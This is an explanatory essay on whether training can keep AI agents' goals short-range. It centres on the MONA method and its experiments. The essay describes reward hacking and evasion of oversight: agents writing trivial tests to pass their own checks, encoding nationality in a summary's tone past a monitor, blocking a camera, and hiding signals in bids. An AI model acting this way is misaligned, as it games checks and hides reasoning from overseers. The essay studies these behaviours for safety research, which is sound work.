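Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss than good behaviour, though a model may also be playing a part in what it treats as fiction. Suspicion of a test therefore weakens the evidence from both good and bad behaviour. Researchers can compare cases where a model mentions a possible test with cases where it doesn't, but the second group may be very small, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

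### Whose purposes do AI agents serve?

In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) argues that current AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, act for purposes, but that these are imposed from outside, while living things have purposes of their own. Shea doesn't think that only living matter could have its own purposes. Shea thinks AI systems could develop in that direction and already show "tiny hints" of it, but that developers could instead choose to make them more powerful tools.

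Even if this is right, it doesn't settle how far ahead an agent looks. Someone could give a stamp agent the goal of building the largest album a century from now, and its goal horizon would be a century even though the purpose came from outside. An animal looking for its next meal has a purpose of its own, but that purpose may extend only a few hours ahead.

It is also hard to say what makes a purpose external. Shea holds that AI systems lack purposes of their own even when they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The CoinRun agent, for example, tended to go right instead of getting the coin, which nobody wanted. Shea's view seems reasonable here because training produced that tendency. But natural selection produced an animal's hunger, and the hunger is still the animal's own, so an outside cause can't be enough to make a purpose external.

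Shea answers that purposes in nature arise together with goal-directed behaviour, in a way that current AI lacks. One possible version of this difference is that an animal's search for food helps keep it alive, so it can keep searching, whereas a trained maze agent that walks to a red cross does nothing to keep itself in existence. The contrast is less clear during training, when a computation that helps earn reward also helps preserve itself. It would be less clear still for an AI that acted to remain in use. If developers kept it because of what it did, its behaviour would help explain why it was still there, much as an animal's does.

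In an earlier essay, *Representation and Agency*, Shea (2026) argues that systems become more like agents when they have better ways of keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour unified around a purpose. Engineers would have to build in these abilities or produce them through training. Current models vary a great deal by this standard. Qwen3-235B took up the drifting goal of the agent it replaced, while GPT-5.1 kept to the goal in its system prompt. GPT-5.1 was therefore more unified in its purpose, but it changed its goal as soon as someone rewrote that prompt and showed no sign of attachment to the earlier one.

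## Can training be arranged to keep goals short-range, and at what cost?

A collector might want an AI agent that can plan a year of stamp buying but doesn't care how the year turns out. Such an agent would have a long competence horizon and a short goal horizon. Researchers have proposed several ways to build one, most of which ensure that training never rewards an agent for setting something up now and exploiting it later. This makes some long-range goals less likely, but an agent could still learn one from human writing.

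### Approval, bounded services and process

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, which take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly. The overseer may like an action because of where it leads, but the agent only has to predict the rating. By 2018, alignment researchers were also discussing myopic reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score each action. A person who can't do a backflip could use this method to teach one to a simulated robot, but they would have to work out which movements deserved credit, which ordinary reinforcement learning does automatically.

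Eric Drexler suggested in 2019 that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services, each doing a bounded task, instead of one general agent. For a stamp dealer, one service might search for listings, another check for forgeries and a third draft letters. None would need a goal about the whole collection. But if the dealer replaced services based on how much the collection grew each year, that selection would lengthen the feedback horizon, as deleting agents with thin albums each month did.

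In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for supervising how a system reaches its answers rather than the outcomes of those answers. For example, a person might score each step of an argument. This doesn't make a learner myopic if training gives each step credit for later scores, because the learner can then earn reward for a step that makes high scores easier to get later. Designers therefore have to decide both what to score and which earlier actions get credit for each score.

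### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed the most detailed proposal of this kind, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy with at least two steps that work only in combination.

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to the whole return, which adds later rewards to the immediate one. MONA replaces those later rewards with a judgement that the overseer makes at the time:

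Iₜ + Aₜ

Here Iₜ is the immediate reward at step t, and Aₜ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. What actually happens later does not affect the action's score.

Suppose the stamp agent has a two-day episode with no discounting. On Monday it can buy stamps, write to other collectors, or point its stamp-counting camera at a mirror. With the mirror, the camera counts each of Tuesday's five stamps ten times. The overseer doesn't know this and expects an ordinary Tuesday.

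| Monday's action | Monday's count | Tuesday's count | Overseer's forecast for Tuesday | Ordinary return | MONA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from the dealer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Write to collectors | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Turn the camera | 0 | 50 | 5 | 50 | 5 |

Ordinary training favours turning the camera, while MONA favours writing letters. The overseer didn't have to recognise the trick, only to see no benefit in moving the camera. Jiang and colleagues' method for training negotiators also scores one response at a time, but it learns its forecasts from how conversations ended, so in the camera example its forecasts would come to include the 50.

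Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this point. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if its action can change its reward by changing that thing. With ordinary training, the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward in the episode. With MONA, it has one only over the present state, the immediate reward and the approval. So the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about what it is doing now, which is single-step reward hacking. The theorem is about what training rewards and doesn't establish what the trained network wants.

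The MONA paper also proves that MONA can in principle perform very well. If the approval equals the true value of acting perfectly from then on, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the value of continuing as some expert would, the resulting agent does at least as well as that expert, for the same reason that improving one response at a time can improve a whole negotiation.

Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a shorter horizon always prevents long-range hacks, because a myopic agent can begin one by accident. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that counts only the next reward takes the first path and gets a total of 91. An agent that counts the next two rewards takes the second path, because their sum is 9 rather than −9, and gets a total of −91. The first step of a hack may likewise happen to look good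 on its own. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a process that searches for hacks.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The MONA paper compares its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each setting, both methods received the same feedback, so the difference was how far training carried rewards back to earlier actions.

In the first setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but it was not instructed to judge how well they covered the problem. The score for the code was the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. The prompt described the model as a bad programmer because, without that description, the model was already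 too good at these problems to improve much.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was exploiting the scoring. When asked to sort a list, it wrote ten identical tests using an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Later it often wrote code that returned a constant. The MONA agent sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less training reward but did better on separate tests that the model hadn't written.

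It isn't obvious why MONA should avoid easy tests, since an easy test can be correct. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, put this to Lindner, one of MONA's developers. Lindner thought the model scoring the tests probably gave thorough ones higher scores, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. Lindner expected MONA would still not produce trivial tests if they did, because the model wasn't initially inclined to write them and training would not push it to start. Filan was less sure, since trivial tests are also the shortest and simplest. MONA removed the extra reward for easy tests, but the agent's good behaviour also depended on the overseer's preferences and the model's initial tendencies.

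The agents in this setting sometimes found a single-step hack too. They wrote code that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer instead of solving the problem. MONA isn't designed to stop this, and the researchers relied on the length penalty to discourage it.

The second setting was about hidden reasoning. The model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. In the artificial data, the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while comparing income with expenses gave the correct decision 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was

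0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

In five runs with each method, MONA reached roughly this score and ordinary training exceeded it. Both kinds of agent almost entirely avoided the monitor's penalty. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and to use that tone when making its decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's didn't.

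The monitor's penalty did not cause the ordinary agent to hide this information. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed nationality through tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, and that this tendency shaped the strategies it tried.

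The third setting, Camera Dropbox, had longer episodes. An agent on a 4-by-4 grid got a reward of 1 for each of two boxes it pushed into a hole, and lost 0.01 per move. If a camera detected a box going in, the episode ended. The intended behaviour was to push in one box, but the agent could get almost twice as much reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both.

Here the researchers varied how many steps of reward the training counted, from one to the full 50. They calculated the approval from a policy that behaved as intended, and sometimes added random errors. With accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box when the horizon was one step, but learned to block the camera when the horizon was longer. As the approval became less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors some horizons gave good performance without hacking.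 When blocking the camera took more boxes, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. In practice, developers wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

MONA also removed a hack that an agent had already learned. When training started from a neural network that always blocked the camera, MONA trained it to push in a single box instead. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't just keep agents from discovering the hack.

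In a fourth setting, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes by hiding information in their bids, but under both ordinary training and MONA they eventually went back to bidding up to their limits. The result was inconclusive because ordinary training never produced a lasting strategy for MONA to prevent.

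These experiments show that agents didn't learn particular long-range strategies when training gave no reward for them, but none measured how far ahead the agents' goals extended. A MONA-trained agent could have a long-range goal, such as owning the largest stamp album of all time, and still receive full approval for writing letters on Monday.

### When approval depends on outcomes

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve, and Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options. In the safest, the overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. This restricts the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. A less restrictive option is to estimate the action's value assuming the agent will continue, without watching how it does so. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the real outcome and bases approval on it, which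 recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

Intermediate options can let hacks back in. In the loan setting, the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary because this led the fixed copy to make the rewarded decision. Training was still myopic, but the approval now reflected what the trick would achieve. A prediction market could cause the same problem if its traders noticed the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward.

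Real overseers are also imperfect, and an AI system may have to learn to approximate their judgement. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested this by training simple classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to hacking, and using the difference between the two predictions as approval. The table compares the best result with the original project's released data for neural networks. Heath reports these data but did not train new agents to reproduce them.

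| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned-approval agent never hacked, but it also rarely did the task. An agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little chance to exploit the camera. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and mostly ran each set-up once. Longer training might have made the agent more useful or led it to hack, so this result is weak evidence on whether learned approval is safe.

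### Can an overseer replace hindsight?

Critics' first objection to myopic training is that it discards useful information. With ordinary training, a collector can wait to see which letters bring replies, and the agent learns which kinds of letter to write. MONA instead relies on an overseer to predict the replies. If the overseer wrongly thinks flattery annoys other collectors, the agent learns not to flatter them, even if flattery would bring more stamps.

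In the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder but later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would have difficulty producing such a move, because human overseers would not have seen its value in advance. Ordinary training could reward it because Go has an unambiguous winner. In tasks without a reliable score, an equally baffling action might be brilliant or might exploit a flaw in the scoring, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

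Approval may also reward the far-sighted planning that it was supposed to make unnecessary. For any set of approval scores M(s, a), we can construct ordinary rewards that make the same actions best:

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. In the stamp example, writing letters scores 12 on Monday and leads to a Tuesday whose best score is 12, so R is 0. Buying scores 10 and leads to a Tuesday whose best score is 5, so R is 5. In both cases, R equals the number of stamps the action brings in on Monday. An agent that learns how letters lead to stamps could therefore do well under either kind of training, and might develop the goal of getting stamps.

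Filan also raised an objection that Richard Ngo made in 2020. Suppose an AI has to write a bestseller one paragraph at a time, and plans to fill the later chapters with pro-AI propaganda. To score the opening paragraph, the overseer imagines how the book will continue. The imagined propaganda might persuade the overseer, or the overseer might see only that the book will sell. Either way, the opening gets a high score and training strengthens the whole plan. An overseer who can't imagine the later chapters in that much detail avoids this problem, but may also be unable to reward good plans that depend on those details.

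Defenders of myopic training reply that mistakes in approval usually do less damage than mistakes in reward. If a camera overcounts stamps, ordinary training encourages every earlier action that helps to exploit it. With approval, each of those actions has to look good to the overseer when the agent takes it. Lindner argued that the preparations for a hack usually look strange to people, and that even a slight preference for an ordinary action is enough to discourage them. This reply is weaker for the book example, because a good opening paragraph looks the same whatever the author plans for later.

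Overseers can also spend weeks assessing an action that an agent chose in seconds, or use other AI systems to check parts of it. If that makes the overseer more capable than the agent, the loss of hindsight matters less. Another suggestion is to let the overseer see the outcome before scoring each action. That would recover much of the lost information, but it is risky. In the loan experiment, approval based on results rewarded the hidden signal.

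Developers may doubt that myopic training is worth the lost performance, since they can correct the hacks they notice one by one and have no obvious reason to prevent the ones they don't. But preventing an unnoticed hack can still bring a visible benefit. Suppose ordinary training teaches a coding agent to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. The company might blame the resulting failures on bad luck, then find that a myopically trained agent's code fails less often. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for much more capable systems whose strategies people might not understand. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

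Both sides can accept that a model trained myopically can still have long-range goals. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model might pursue reward hacks because of a character its developers gave it, even if reinforcement learning doesn't encourage them. An agent could also reason about its future and choose an action that commits it to a longer plan. MONA does little to discourage such an action if it looks acceptable to the overseer. Context swapping, which moves learners between copies of an environment, has a similar limit, since it removes a benefit of influencing the future but not any desire to influence it.

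### Does useful work need long-term goals?

Training that prevented long-term goals would be of limited use if valuable work required agents to have them. Carlsmith considers whether it does, mainly for AI safety research. Much of that research consists of tasks whose results people can judge fairly soon, such as finding bugs in code, running short experiments, testing security or drafting papers. An agent could do these well while caring only about the result of the current task. People could take responsibility for the longer-term effects, for instance by checking whether a proposal would poison the drinking water in a century.

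The case for long-term goals is stronger for projects that are both long and beyond human ability. Some researchers think that making AI safe will require such a project, and that only a powerful AI aiming at distant results could complete it. Carlsmith replies with the example of someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. They ask an AI for a plan, and then for the next step as circumstances change. The AI optimises only for the reward it gets for each suggestion. If the person can recognise good suggestions, the AI's best way to earn that reward is to make suggestions that actually lead towards the billion dollars.

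In this example the plan covers more than a year, but the AI's goal extends only to the reward for its latest suggestion. Carlsmith compares this to a series of separate agents, each concerned with a very short period. The person supplies the long-term goal and keeps choosing whether to continue.

The example works only if recognising a good plan is easier than inventing one. That is often true of a mathematical proof, which a reader can check line by line, but less true of a business plan whose flaws appear only after months. If the person can't tell good plans from bad ones, Carlsmith expects the AI to produce plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans for taking over the world. This would still be a serious failure. His expectation also holds only if the AI cares about nothing beyond its immediate reward.

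Carlsmith also takes seriously the worry that developers may not have enough control over training to produce an agent with only short-term goals, even if they want one. Another worry is that an AI that writes excellent plans for immediate reward could become dangerous with a small change, for example if someone connected it to software that carried out every plan without a person checking it. The agent's own goal would still be short-range, but the combined system would pursue a distant result.

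Even if none of these problems arises, competition may lead companies to train agents with long-term goals. An agent that waits for a person to judge each step could be slower than one that pursues next year's profit directly, and a company might accept the added risk to gain speed. Carlsmith thinks people might well train systems with long-term goals even if safety research doesn't need them.
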